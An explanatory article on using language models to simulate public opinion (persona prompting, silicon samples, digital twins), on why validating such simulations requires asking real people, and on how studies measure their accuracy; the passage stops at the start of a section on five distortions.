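# Validating simulated perspectives against real people, and designs that combine the two

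## Simulated perspectives and the people they stand for

A simulated perspective is the output of a language model that someone presents as what a particular person or group thinks, or would think if asked. Social scientists and market researchers use such outputs for trial runs of surveys and experiments. AI developers can also use them when deciding how their systems should answer questions on which the public disagrees.

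Suppose a user who is unsure whether to end a pregnancy asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot could refer her to a doctor, explain the moral arguments, ask about her circumstances or decline to discuss the matter. The company that runs it must choose, but its staff disagree and doubt that their own opinions should decide the matter. They could show the possible replies to 1,000 people, chosen to resemble the country's population as a group, and ask which is best. Or they could write 1,000 short descriptions of people, send each one to a language model with the same question, and count the answers the same afternoon.

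Both routes have precedents. *What are human values* (2024) presents Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure in which a language model interviews real people about the values that should guide a reply in a given situation. According to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post about that work, the trial used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice. *democratic ai constitution round robin debate and synthesis* is an online proposal for drafting a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train or steer an AI model. In this proposal, the model both asks the questions and answers them, writing as "Liberals", "Environmentalists" and other groups.

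### Three ways to build a simulation

Persona prompting takes the least work. The developer tells the model to answer as someone with stated traits, such as a 58-year-old churchgoing woman from Ohio who votes Republican, then asks the question and gets one answer. The description can be much shorter. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) told models only to answer as men or as women, and had them rate how much a claim might harm particular groups. Fact-checkers make this judgement when they choose what to review first.

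A silicon sample is a set of persona-prompted answers used in place of a survey sample. In the standard procedure, as described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the researcher treats each call to the model as one draw from the range of answers that people of that description would give, then adds up the draws. This assumes that the model's answers vary the way people's do. In one of the paper's tests, a model chose the same option in all 200 calls, yet when asked in a single call to describe the spread of answers, it correctly gave 70% to 30%. The company could therefore get two different pictures of public opinion from the same model, depending on whether it asks for individual answers or for percentages. It also has to choose the model, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how many traits to put in each description and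 how to sample answers on a rating scale. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies these four decisions as ones that might change how well a silicon sample agrees with human data.

A digital twin is a simulation of one specific person. The prompt contains that person's own record, which may include earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, and the model predicts how they would answer new questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large efforts: Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people, and Toubia and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,058 people and compared them with their twins. A twin can't be built until the real person has answered some questions, so the company in the example would still need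 its 1,000 volunteers once. After that, it could question the twins as often as it liked. It could also check any twin's answers against those of the volunteer it simulates, which it cannot do with a persona because no particular person corresponds to "58, Ohio, Republican".

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a large collection of human answers, each stored with the question and, often, some facts about the person who gave it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns higher probability to the answers people chose. The fine-tuned model can then estimate how likely each answer to a new question is. The training data can come from surveys or experiments. Hullman and colleagues discuss Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Binz's team tested it on participants whose answers they had kept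 out of training, and on whole experiments they had kept out. The test on new experiments matters more to the company, because nobody may ever have surveyed its question. Developers can combine the methods, for instance by giving personas to a fine-tuned model. Any collection of personas or twins meant to stand for a population is a simulated public.

### The origin of silicon sampling

In *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced and named silicon sampling. They turned the recorded traits of each real participant in several American surveys, including the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, into a first-person backstory and had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continue the text. One backstory introduces a young, white, upper-class man, a conservative and a strong Republican, who is about to list four words for typical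 Democratic Party supporters. GPT-3 supplied "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

The backstories came from a representative survey for a statistical reason. Let V be a vote or an opinion and B a backstory. The share of the population that holds V is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

People who write on the internet do not represent the population of any country, so the mix of backstories implicit in a model's training text, P(B), is skewed. Silicon sampling replaces that mix with the survey's and uses the model only to estimate P(V | B), the probability that a person with backstory B holds opinion V.

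Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people favour one of the chatbot's replies, and the country is 40% younger and 60% older. True support is then 48%. A model that reproduced both groups' opinions perfectly, but had learned from text written 70% by younger people, would put support at 54%. Using backstories that match the country's age mix would correct this to 48%. But if the model wrongly put older people's support at 30%, the corrected figure would be 42%, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the error.

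Argyle and colleagues call the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of real groups its algorithmic fidelity. They asked for repeated evidence on four points: that readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones, that readers can infer the persona's traits from the answers, that the answers follow naturally from the prompt, and that attitudes, demographics and behaviour are related as they are in human data. For the four-word lists, they hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 texts. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by humans, a difference well within chance. This is good evidence on the first point but weak evidence about opinion, because a judge with a handful of lists can tell whether "Socialist" is a plausible thing for a Republican to write, but not whether the model writes it as often as Republicans do.

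They wrote that fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, and they recommended silicon samples, within American politics, as a way to explore hypotheses before paying for a study with people. Later tests were less favourable. A review of 25 studies, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), found mixed evidence, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT 5.4, a far newer model, still diverge meaningfully from human ones. Only people's answers can show whether P(V | B) is right for a new question, so justifying the use of simulated answers in place of real ones still requires asking people. This problem is the validation regress. Neumann and colleagues note that collecting the human data for such a check can cost about as much as a traditional survey.

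### Whose values an AI should start from

A poor simulation gives a market researcher a poor forecast, but an AI developer may build the result into a system that talks to millions of people. Jan Leike (2023), who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that chatbots already face value questions such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. He expected harder ones to follow, such as which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. His post's subtitle, *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models*, refers to a much older proposal for handing such questions back to humanity.

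Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal to give a superintelligent AI. He rejected both a list of principles from the programmers and simply doing what people say. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. The AI would work out what everyone would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. The calculation starts from a set of people, which later writing calls the extrapolation base, and Yudkowsky chose "humanity's billions as they exist today". He pictured a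 detailed model of each person's mind, though he allowed that very crude modelling from very little information might predict some aspects correctly.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page on the proposal, considers whether the base could include only the people who contributed to the AI project, with the system modelling everybody else. The argument for this is that if including all of humanity is right, the contributors' own extrapolated wishes will lead the system to do so. Arbital accepts this reasoning for the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, because the living can bring them in later if a large enough majority would want to on reflection. It rejects the reasoning for living people because they will inhabit the resulting future, leaving them out would be unfair, and rival parties could agree on "everyone alive" as a boundary. The base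 therefore includes young children and uncontacted tribes, although they cannot vote on anything. Under this proposal the AI models everyone, but only the wishes of people in the base have weight of their own. An outsider's wishes count only as far as the people in the base turn out to care about them, however accurately the AI models that outsider.

### Three jobs for a simulation

The company with the chatbot could use its 1,000 personas for several purposes, and success at one is no evidence of success at another.

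A company may want a prediction of how many people would prefer each reply. The test is then to compare the prediction with a human benchmark, real people's answers to the same question, at the level of detail the company will use. Suppose the model overstates support among the young by ten points and understates it by ten among an equal number of older people. The national figure would be right, but a company that adjusted the reply to the user's age would be wrong about both groups. Researchers often check a model on some questions and then trust it on related ones. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploration but unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, since a good match on the old questions cannot rule out a systematic error on the new one. Extrapolated volition is even harder to test as a prediction, because the better-informed people whose wishes it describes do not exist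 and cannot be surveyed.

The staff may instead want only to know what they have overlooked. A persona of a teenager whose parents read her messages might lead them to consider that a frank reply could expose her. They can judge that concern on its merits, even if the persona is wrong about teenagers in every other respect. For this purpose, the simulation needs to turn up considerations the staff lacked and miss few that the people concerned would have raised, but it does not need to get percentages right. Omissions are hard to detect from the simulation alone, because a list of good arguments does not show what is missing from it. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar use in research, where a simulated run of a study can reveal, for example, that participants may misunderstand the task, and the researcher then fixes the design before running the study with human subjects. The wording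 of the prompt limits what can turn up. The constitution proposal instructs its "Environmentalists" to emphasize environmental stewardship and climate action, and the model will do so. The result may contain decent arguments, but as evidence of what environmentalists think, it mostly reflects what the prompt's writer already believed about them.

The remaining job is to stand in for people's decision or consent. Even if the personas' tally exactly matched what 1,000 people would have given, the company would be wrong to announce that the public chose the reply, because no member of the public was asked. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because asking gives the patient the chance to refuse, to change her mind or to object to the options on offer. The relevant test is whether the people affected had a say, or at least agreed to let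 something else represent them, rather than whether the prediction was accurate. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues along these lines that language models can serve some democratic functions but cannot, even in principle, serve others.

A fair reply is that when a patient is unconscious, doctors go by what she would have wanted, and a good guess is then better than none. But they do this because they cannot ask her, and most adults with an opinion about a chatbot can be asked. Yudkowsky held that between humans, the matter is settled once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He was less sure about his own proposal. He would have liked to know that his choices played some part in the extrapolation, since that would lend "a sense of meaning and participation", but he guessed that the scheme could work without it.

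Participation has effects that researchers can measure. In the Moral Graph Elicitation trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the outcome was fair even if the others had not voted their own value the wisest. Researchers can prompt a persona to report that it feels well represented, but that report would be another prediction about someone who never took part.

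## Why checking a simulated viewpoint leads back to real people

The company's 1,000 personas have picked a reply to the question about ending a pregnancy, and the staff would like to treat the tally as a forecast of what the public would prefer. The validation regress stands in their way. It rests on three premises:

1. A simulation can take the place of a survey only on questions that nobody has yet put to the people concerned.
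2. To find out how accurate it is on such a question, someone has to put the question to them.
3. Its accuracy on questions that people have already answered counts as evidence only if it carries over to the new one, and whether it does depends on what people would say to the new one.

If all three hold, showing that a simulation is an adequate substitute for asking people requires asking some people. The regress ends as soon as somebody runs the survey, but the simulation was meant to make that survey unnecessary.

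### Are the premises true?

The premise about usefulness applies only when simulated answers replace real ones. Simulated answers can also sharpen the estimate from a small survey or help a researcher decide what to ask in a large one, and in both cases real people still answer the question. Sometimes, though, researchers turn to simulation because they can't or shouldn't ask people. Neumann and colleagues mention surveys that would expose respondents to harmful content or give away trade secrets. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate elites, small minorities, people in the past, and respondents who can complete a questionnaire that would exhaust a human. Simulation would be most useful in these cases, but its errors would also be hardest to catch. For example, if simulated voters from 1890 report strong support for a policy, researchers can't survey real voters from that year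 to check.

Researchers have pointed to three kinds of evidence, other than people's answers, that a simulation is accurate: judges cannot tell simulated answers from human ones, the model gives sensible reasons for its choices, and the results agree with economic theory. Hullman and colleagues find each of these weak. A model's stated reasons can leave out parts of the prompt that systematically affect its answers. Agreement with theory may even be a bad sign, because models often behave more rationally than people in decision tasks, and the aim is to predict people.

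Human answers are an imperfect measure too. The same person may answer the same question differently a few weeks later, and many published findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so a single small study is an unreliable benchmark. A better benchmark requires a larger or repeated survey, which means asking more people.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) illustrates the remaining question, whether a prompt carries over to new settings, with a dictator game. One player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. Suppose that people with $20 offer between $6 and $9. A researcher who tries enough prompts will find one that reproduces this, such as "you randomly offer between $6 and $9". The prompt "you are self-interested but fair" might reproduce it just as well. With only $5 to divide, the random-offer prompt makes no sense because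 the player can't offer $6, while the fairness prompt can still guide the model. Testing the prompts on a held-out half of the $20 data would not reveal this difference, since both would pass.

Manning and Horton saw the same thing in experiments. They built one set of agents from historical figures and another from Myers-Briggs personality types, which they regard as pseudo-scientific. These agents sometimes matched human play in one version of a game but failed on other versions. Accuracy did carry over for agents whose prompts described different depths of strategic reasoning, which the game was designed to study. On four new games, these agents cut prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with a model that had no such instructions. A good theory of why people answer as they do is therefore a reason to expect accuracy to carry over. But the theory may not apply to a new question, and checking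 whether it does requires testing against real people again.

### Checking first or checking afterwards

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining simulation with human data, using terms from Kozlowski and Evans (2025). In validate-then-simulate, the company would collect human answers to ten questions about medical advice, find that its personas' answers match, and then rely on the personas alone for an eleventh question. In simulate-then-validate, it would have the personas rank twenty draft replies and then survey people about the top three.

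The regress applies fully to validate-then-simulate, because real people never answer the question being studied. Hullman and colleagues found published claims of this kind that generalize far beyond what was validated. One team confirmed that models behave like people in trust games and concluded that researchers could use them to study human trust more broadly.

Simulate-then-validate avoids the regress because the final check is against real people, but it saves less and has other problems, including false leads. Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated 156 psychology and management studies with language models. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant in human samples became significant in simulated ones. A company that follows such leads will spend its survey budget on differences that don't exist. Small effects are especially risky. In four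 simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues (2024), the models got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two misses were among the smaller effects.

A less noticeable problem is that the personas may reject the draft the public would like most. If they rank it seventeenth, even a careful survey of the top three will not reveal the mistake. Adding two or three randomly chosen rejected drafts to the survey would give the company some idea of how well the personas screen drafts.

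### When simulated answers can stand in unadjusted

Hullman and colleagues give two conditions that would have to hold for the company's validate-then-simulate plan to work. They take both from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), which treats a model as a black box and examines when economists can trust conclusions drawn from its output.

The first condition is no training leakage. A model that saw the test questions and their results during training may do well on them from memory and badly on everything else. Suppose its error averages 2 percentage points on questions from its training data and 12 on others. Famous survey questions are easy to find and have published answers, so 80% of the company's test questions were in the training data, compared with only 10% of all the questions it wants to use the personas for. The test will show an average error of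 4 points, but the average across all those intended questions is 11.

Ludwig and colleagues express the leakage for a question as

P(in training data | chosen for the test) / P(in training data) − 1

If we treat all questions alike, this is 0.8 / 0.1 − 1 = 7 in the example. The test is fair if the quantity is zero, or at least unrelated to how well the model does.

To see whether leakage happens with data that economists use, they gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each one passed. The model was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always predicting failure would have done slightly better, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. When they supplied only the first half of a description, GPT-4o completed 344 of the descriptions word for word, which is stronger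 evidence of leakage. It still completed 330 when told to use no information from after the bill's introduction.

A researcher can rule out leakage by using a model whose developer published its weights before the test questions existed, or by testing on confidential documents that never reached the internet. But according to Hullman and colleagues, the models that imitate people best are the largest proprietary ones, whose developers typically do not disclose the training data. Few researchers have checked for leakage. A review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects found only one that used new scenarios.

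The second condition is that the model's errors leave the target estimate unchanged. This depends on the pattern of the errors more than their size, as Hullman and colleagues illustrate with donations and political party. In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, supporters of party A give $50 to a charity on average and supporters of party B give $46, a real difference of $4. The model overstates A's donations by $3 and understates B's by $3. With equal numbers in each party, the errors average zero and the overall mean of $48 is right. But the simulated difference is $53 − $43 = $10, two and a half times the real one.

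In general, let Z be 1 for supporters of A and 0 for supporters of B, let β be the real difference between them, and let ε be the model's error for each person. An analysis of the simulated answers will find

β + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

where the covariance Cov(Z, ε) measures how far the errors go along with party. With the parties equal in size and the model's error δ higher for A than for B, Var(Z) is 1/4 and Cov(Z, ε) is δ/4, so the analysis finds β + δ. Here that is $4 + $6. If the model had erred in the other direction, the analysis would have found −$2 and named the wrong party as the more generous.

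Conversely, a model that overstates everyone's donation by $20 predicts individual donations poorly but gets the average difference between the parties exactly right.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion is safe. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) describes how researchers usually analyze political and social texts. They label the documents, increasingly with a language model, and then run a regression to explain the labels. Egami and colleagues (2024) simulated using model labels that are 90% accurate directly in the regression. Hullman and colleagues report that, in this simulation, the estimate could be off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

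A model with 90% accuracy could do this. Suppose 500 men and 500 women answer a yes-or-no question, and half of each group says yes. The model gets 900 answers right, and its 100 mistakes all turn a woman's no into a yes. Support then appears to be 70% among women and 50% among men, a false gap of 20 points. Generating more simulated answers makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

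Experiments with digital twins rely on a similar assumption. When each twin sees two versions of a message, any error peculiar to that twin cancels in the comparison, but only if the model is not itself biased toward one version. Perkowski (2025) calls this the treatment-invariant simulation assumption.

To know that its personas' errors have this harmless pattern on a question nobody has answered, the company would need to compare the personas' answers with people's answers to that question. Hullman and colleagues describe a technical form of the regress when they remark that a researcher who could be confident of the error pattern would no longer need the simulation.

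### Asking about a random sample of questions

The best reply to the regress is that researchers do have to ask people, but only about some of the items. Ludwig and colleagues point out that if a researcher lists all the items of interest and draws the test items at random, leakage no longer biases the test. Memorised items will make up about the same share of the sample as of the whole list, so accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of accuracy across the list.

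Manning and Horton did this on a large scale. They started from a game in which each player requests an amount between 11 and 20 and gets a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. They varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the way the money is shared and other features to define 883,320 games, almost none of which anyone can have played before. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. Then they compared the results with the predictions of agents they had built months earlier from human data on the original game.

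In the average game, these agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people actually made as the same model did without special instructions. They also did better than a standard game-theoretic equilibrium, by a factor of 1.38, and an established psychological model of how far ahead players think, by a factor of 1.48. People played only about one in 590 of the 883,320 games, but those games were a random sample, so the margins of error apply to the agents' average performance across the full set.

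The company could copy the design. It might list 2,000 combinations of a sensitive question, a type of user and a possible reply, survey people about a random 100 of them, and use the average error on those to estimate the average error on the other 1,900. Choosing the 100 at random would address the worry that their error might not carry over to the rest.

However, the company learns only about averages. The average error could be 4 points while the error on abortion is 30, and the company won't know unless abortion happens to be in the sample. If it cares about differences between age groups, it must also measure the error in those differences, as the donation example shows. The guarantee covers only the 2,000 combinations on the list, so it doesn't extend to a controversy that breaks out next spring. Manning and Horton say that without a correct causal model, no statistical procedure can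 guarantee performance in arbitrary new settings. Their factors are also relative, so a prediction can beat three rivals and still be poor.

### Checks that need few people or none

Neumann and colleagues wanted tests that an organisation could run before paying for a large survey. They tried the tests on nine models, which rated how harmful various claims were, answering as men, as women or as an average person.

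Neumann and colleagues' check of logical consistency uses no human answers. If the simulated women rate a claim's harmfulness at 4 out of 6 on average and the simulated men at 2, the average person's rating must fall between the two. A model that puts it at 5 contradicts its own ratings for men and women. They tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and required the average to fall in between on at least 80% of the claims in a topic. Only 12 combinations passed. A stricter version tests whether one fixed mix of men and women could account for the averages on every claim in a topic. If the model's average implies equal numbers of men and women on one claim and nine men to every woman on the next, it is not describing a single population. On this version, 19 combinations passed.

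Some failures are less serious than others. Some of these models rate men and women almost the same, so the average for everyone can fall just outside the range between them. A model that rates men at 3.0, women at 3.1 and everyone at 3.2 fails the test, but its main fault is a different one, which the other check is designed to catch.

That check compares the simulated groups with what informed people expect. Men and women should agree that "a circle is round" harms nobody, and they should differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. In a small human sample, women rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points more harmful than men did, judging from the published differences. The gap was 3.4 points in the oldest version of GPT-3.5 and 0.07 in GPT-4. Newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, also produced a smaller gap than the human sample. Training GPT-3.5 further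 on human ratings of 40 claims made it match expectations on every topic tested, but its averages became less consistent.

An earlier version of the paper checks whether answers stay stable when the developer updates the model. Neumann and colleagues found statistically significant changes between versions of GPT-3.5, even on harmless test items like the one about the circle. Personas that a company validated in June may therefore answer differently in November.

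The premise about asking people is too strong in one respect, because researchers can use these checks to find out that a simulation is wrong without asking anyone. But passing the checks does not show that a simulation is right. A model that puts men at 2, women at 4 and everyone at 3 is consistent, but it is wrong if real men are at 4 and real women at 2. The expectations in this case also came largely from earlier opinion surveys, so they rely indirectly on human data, and they can be out of date. If women's views on a topic have recently moved towards men's, a model that has picked up the change will fail, and one that repeats the old pattern will pass. Neumann and colleagues present the checks as a filter, and say that a model that passes may still need further testing.

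### Letting simulators check each other

Another cheap signal is whether several models give the same answer to a question. If they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, and the company could spend its survey budget there. Zerhoudi's *Wrong Together* (2026) tested how well this works on 60 questions from the Pew and World Values surveys, with 6 models simulating people in 12 countries. It counted an estimate as invalid if the models' average was more than 10 percentage points from the human figure, and left it unresolved if the samples were too small to tell.

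Disagreement was a good sign that an estimated difference between two countries was invalid (AUC 0.87), and a weaker sign that an estimated level of opinion in a single country was invalid (AUC 0.71). The AUC here is the probability that an invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a valid one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The donation example explains much of the gap. Zerhoudi estimates that all six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors. If every model puts support at about 70% and the truth is 50%, the models agree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. About two thirds of the shared error was also the same in every country. That part disappears when the researcher subtracts one country's estimate from another's, just as a uniform $20 error disappears from the difference between the parties. The remaining third, about a fifth of the total variation,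 differs by country, so it stays in the comparison, and disagreement between the models doesn't reveal it.

Human answers can reveal at least part of the error that models share. Zerhoudi used people's answers from seven countries to estimate how far off the models were on each question, then subtracted that error from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. The models disagreed with each other exactly as much as before, because the correction removed an error they shared. Nobody had to survey the five countries to make the correction, but people elsewhere had to have answered the same questions.

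Using disagreement among the models to decide where to survey people helped modestly. Of the differences between countries that Zerhoudi could resolve, 63.7% were invalid. He then set aside the fifth of differences with the most disagreement, as if sending them to a human survey. Of the resolved differences that remained, 54.8% were still invalid, and about half of all the remaining differences were unresolved. A company that kept the estimates its models agreed on would therefore have kept many bad ones. The models were told only which country to imitate, though, and fuller descriptions might have helped.

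### Views that nobody holds yet

In the cases so far, simulations could be checked against a right answer, which is what people would say if someone asked them. Ludwig and colleagues' framework assumes that the thing in question can be measured in a way researchers would be satisfied with if they could use it everywhere. No such measurement exists for idealized views, such as the wishes in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

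Suppose Maria thinks the chatbot should simply refer the user to a doctor. A simulation predicts that if she had heard from doctors, women who had faced the decision and people who oppose abortion, she would want the chatbot to ask about the user's circumstances first. A survey today records that she prefers the referral. This doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because it is about what she would want after hearing from those people. Agreement wouldn't have shown that it was right either, since a system that always returned people's current opinions would match the survey every time without working out anything about the effects of reflection.

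Asking Maria now can still test parts of the prediction. The simulation has to start from her actual views, and she can say whether it has them right. It also has to predict how she responds to particular pieces of information, which someone can check by giving her that information. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, is an easy case. Someone can tell him that the diamond is in box B and see whether he changes his request. Deliberative polls do something similar with groups, who receive information and discuss it over a weekend or so. The further the idealization goes beyond what a person can go through, the less such evidence supports it. For example, nobody can interview a Maria who thinks a thousand times faster or who has become the person she wishes she were.

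One could instead wait and ask Maria later. If she comes to hold the view the simulation predicted, this looks like confirmation. The simplest way to find out is to show her the predicted view and the reasoning behind it, and ask whether she accepts it as what she would think on reflection.

But the demonstration may produce the agreement it is supposed to detect. Maria reads a fluent argument, presented as her own wiser opinion, and is persuaded. A fluent argument for the opposite view might have persuaded her equally well. A developer can test for this by giving some people the real prediction and others a decoy, argued with equal care. If 80% endorse the real prediction and 75% endorse the decoy, the 80% mostly reflects how persuasive the model is, and only the five-point difference is evidence for the prediction.

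A cleaner method is for the developer to record the prediction and hide it from Maria while she spends some months learning about the question. They then compare the prediction with her conclusion. This keeps the prediction from influencing her, but she is still influenced by whoever chose what she read and whom she met. If two fair-minded programmes of study would lead her to different conclusions, there may be no single reflective view for the simulation to get right, and the problem would then be with the question.

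The objection can also go too far, because idealizing is meant to produce some changes of mind. When Fred hears where the diamond is and switches to box B, we don't say the information contaminated his preference. We need to know whether Maria changed her mind because of something relevant to the chatbot's reply, or because the text was well written and claimed to know her. To test this, she could hear the strongest case against the view, learn that a model wrote the argument, and answer again three months later. If she still holds the view, we have much better reason to call it hers, though this takes far more of her time than a survey would.

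If Maria hears everything and still prefers the referral, the developer can always reply that she hasn't reflected enough. A prediction defended this way can never be shown to be wrong, so the developer should also state beforehand how much reflection would be enough and which answers would count against the simulation.

### How much the regress proves

None of the replies removes the need for human answers. With random sampling, people still have to answer the sampled questions. Consistency checks can expose a bad simulation, but passing them does not show that a simulation is accurate. Models can also agree with one another and still share a large error. For idealized views, the answers needed to check the simulation do not exist, and people's responses can support only the early steps.

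Still, the argument shouldn't rule out every inference from questions people have answered to questions they haven't. Survey researchers make a similar inference when they generalise from 1,000 respondents to a country, and random selection justifies it. Manning and Horton's experiment shows that random selection can also justify generalising from some questions to others, provided that someone can list the questions in advance. Ludwig and colleagues similarly conclude that simulated subjects in surveys and experiments can amplify a small sample of human responses but not fully replace it.

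The company therefore needs some human data, and more from time to time, because opinions change and developers update their models, sometimes without announcing it. How much it needs depends on how far the simulated answers are from the real ones.

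## How closely digital twins and silicon samples match real answers

Different ways of measuring how far simulated answers are from real ones can give conflicting results. Suppose five people rate one of the chatbot's replies on a scale from 1 to 7, and three simulations each predict every person's rating.

| | Ratings of the five people | Exact matches | Accuracy | Correlation | Error in the average | Spread |
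|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | | | | | |
| Simulation A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | none | 0 | none |
| Simulation B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 of 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 point | correct |
| Simulation C | 5, 4, 3, 2, 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | correct |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of people whose answer the simulation gets exactly right. It treats a miss by one point like a miss by five, so researchers who work with rating scales often use a more forgiving score:

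accuracy = 1 − (average distance between simulated and real answers) / (width of the scale)

Simulation A's answers are off by 1.2 points on average on a scale 6 points wide, so it scores 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80. On a yes-or-no question, this score equals the share of exact matches.

Correlation across people measures whether those who gave higher ratings also have higher simulated ratings. Simulation B gets every rating wrong but puts the five people in the correct order. Simulation A gets the average right but doesn't show who liked the reply. Simulation C gets the average and the spread right, so a chart of its ratings would look identical to a chart of the real ones, but four of the five people have the wrong rating. All three have an accuracy between 0.73 and 0.83, so we can't learn much from an accuracy of 0.75 alone.

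People are not perfectly consistent either. If the five people rated the reply again two weeks later, their new ratings might score 0.90 against their old ones. Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure, reasoning that it shouldn't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. Simulation A's relative accuracy would then be 0.80/0.90, or 89%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because picking numbers at random would score 0.67 on average in this example, a relative accuracy of 74%.

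### Two encouraging results

The best-known result for digital twins comes from Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, got a similar figure with questionnaires instead of interviews. A representative sample of Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and shopping choices, which took each person almost two and a half hours over four sessions. The last session repeated 88 questions, most of them from well-known experiments on errors of judgement, and the researchers left those answers out of the twins' prompts. People's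 repeated answers scored 81.7% for accuracy against their first ones, and the twins scored 71.7%, so the twins' relative accuracy was 88%.

Random guessing scored 59.2%, or a relative accuracy of 72% by the same calculation. A fairer summary is that the twins covered a little over half the distance from random guessing to people's own consistency.

The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. One question offered a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. In another experiment, people estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a high or a low number, which normally pulls their estimates towards it. Only about 10% of people knew the correct answer, 54, but nearly 99% of the twins gave it, so the number the twins had seen made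 almost no difference.

### The Columbia mega-study

Toubia and colleagues had not compared their twins with simpler simulations, and their test questions came from famous experiments that may have been in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), most of them at Columbia University, then asked the same participants new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports their 19 studies, with 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and main measures beforehand. *Science Advances* has since published the work, and Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's news release, gives the same numbers of studies, participants and outcomes. Gupta (2026) covered the topic for *Science News* in September, in *AI agents not ready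 to replace humans in behavioral research*.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each participant's full record of more than 500 answers, followed by the new survey with the answers blanked out. They told it to allow for human "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". They also ran the same surveys with two other prompts, one containing only 14 demographic facts about the person and one containing nothing about them.

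| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model achieved nearly nine tenths of the twins' advantage in accuracy over random answers without any information about the person. Adding the other 500 or so answers to 14 demographic facts made almost no difference to accuracy, and the difference of 0.002 is well within chance.

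The personal records improved the correlation, but it stayed low. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, then at a correlation of 0.2 the twins' answers would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The twins captured a little real information about individuals, since their correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes.

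Digital twins can rank people more correctly than demographic personas do without predicting their answers more accurately. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Personas based only on demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins based on the full record might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each, just as the personas are.

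The average twin answer also differed from the average human answer, by 0.35 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the twins' average about as good an estimate as the average of ten people picked at random, which is a poor result for a company that planned to question 1,000 twins.

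### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the errors. They found these patterns by exploring the data and had not predicted them.

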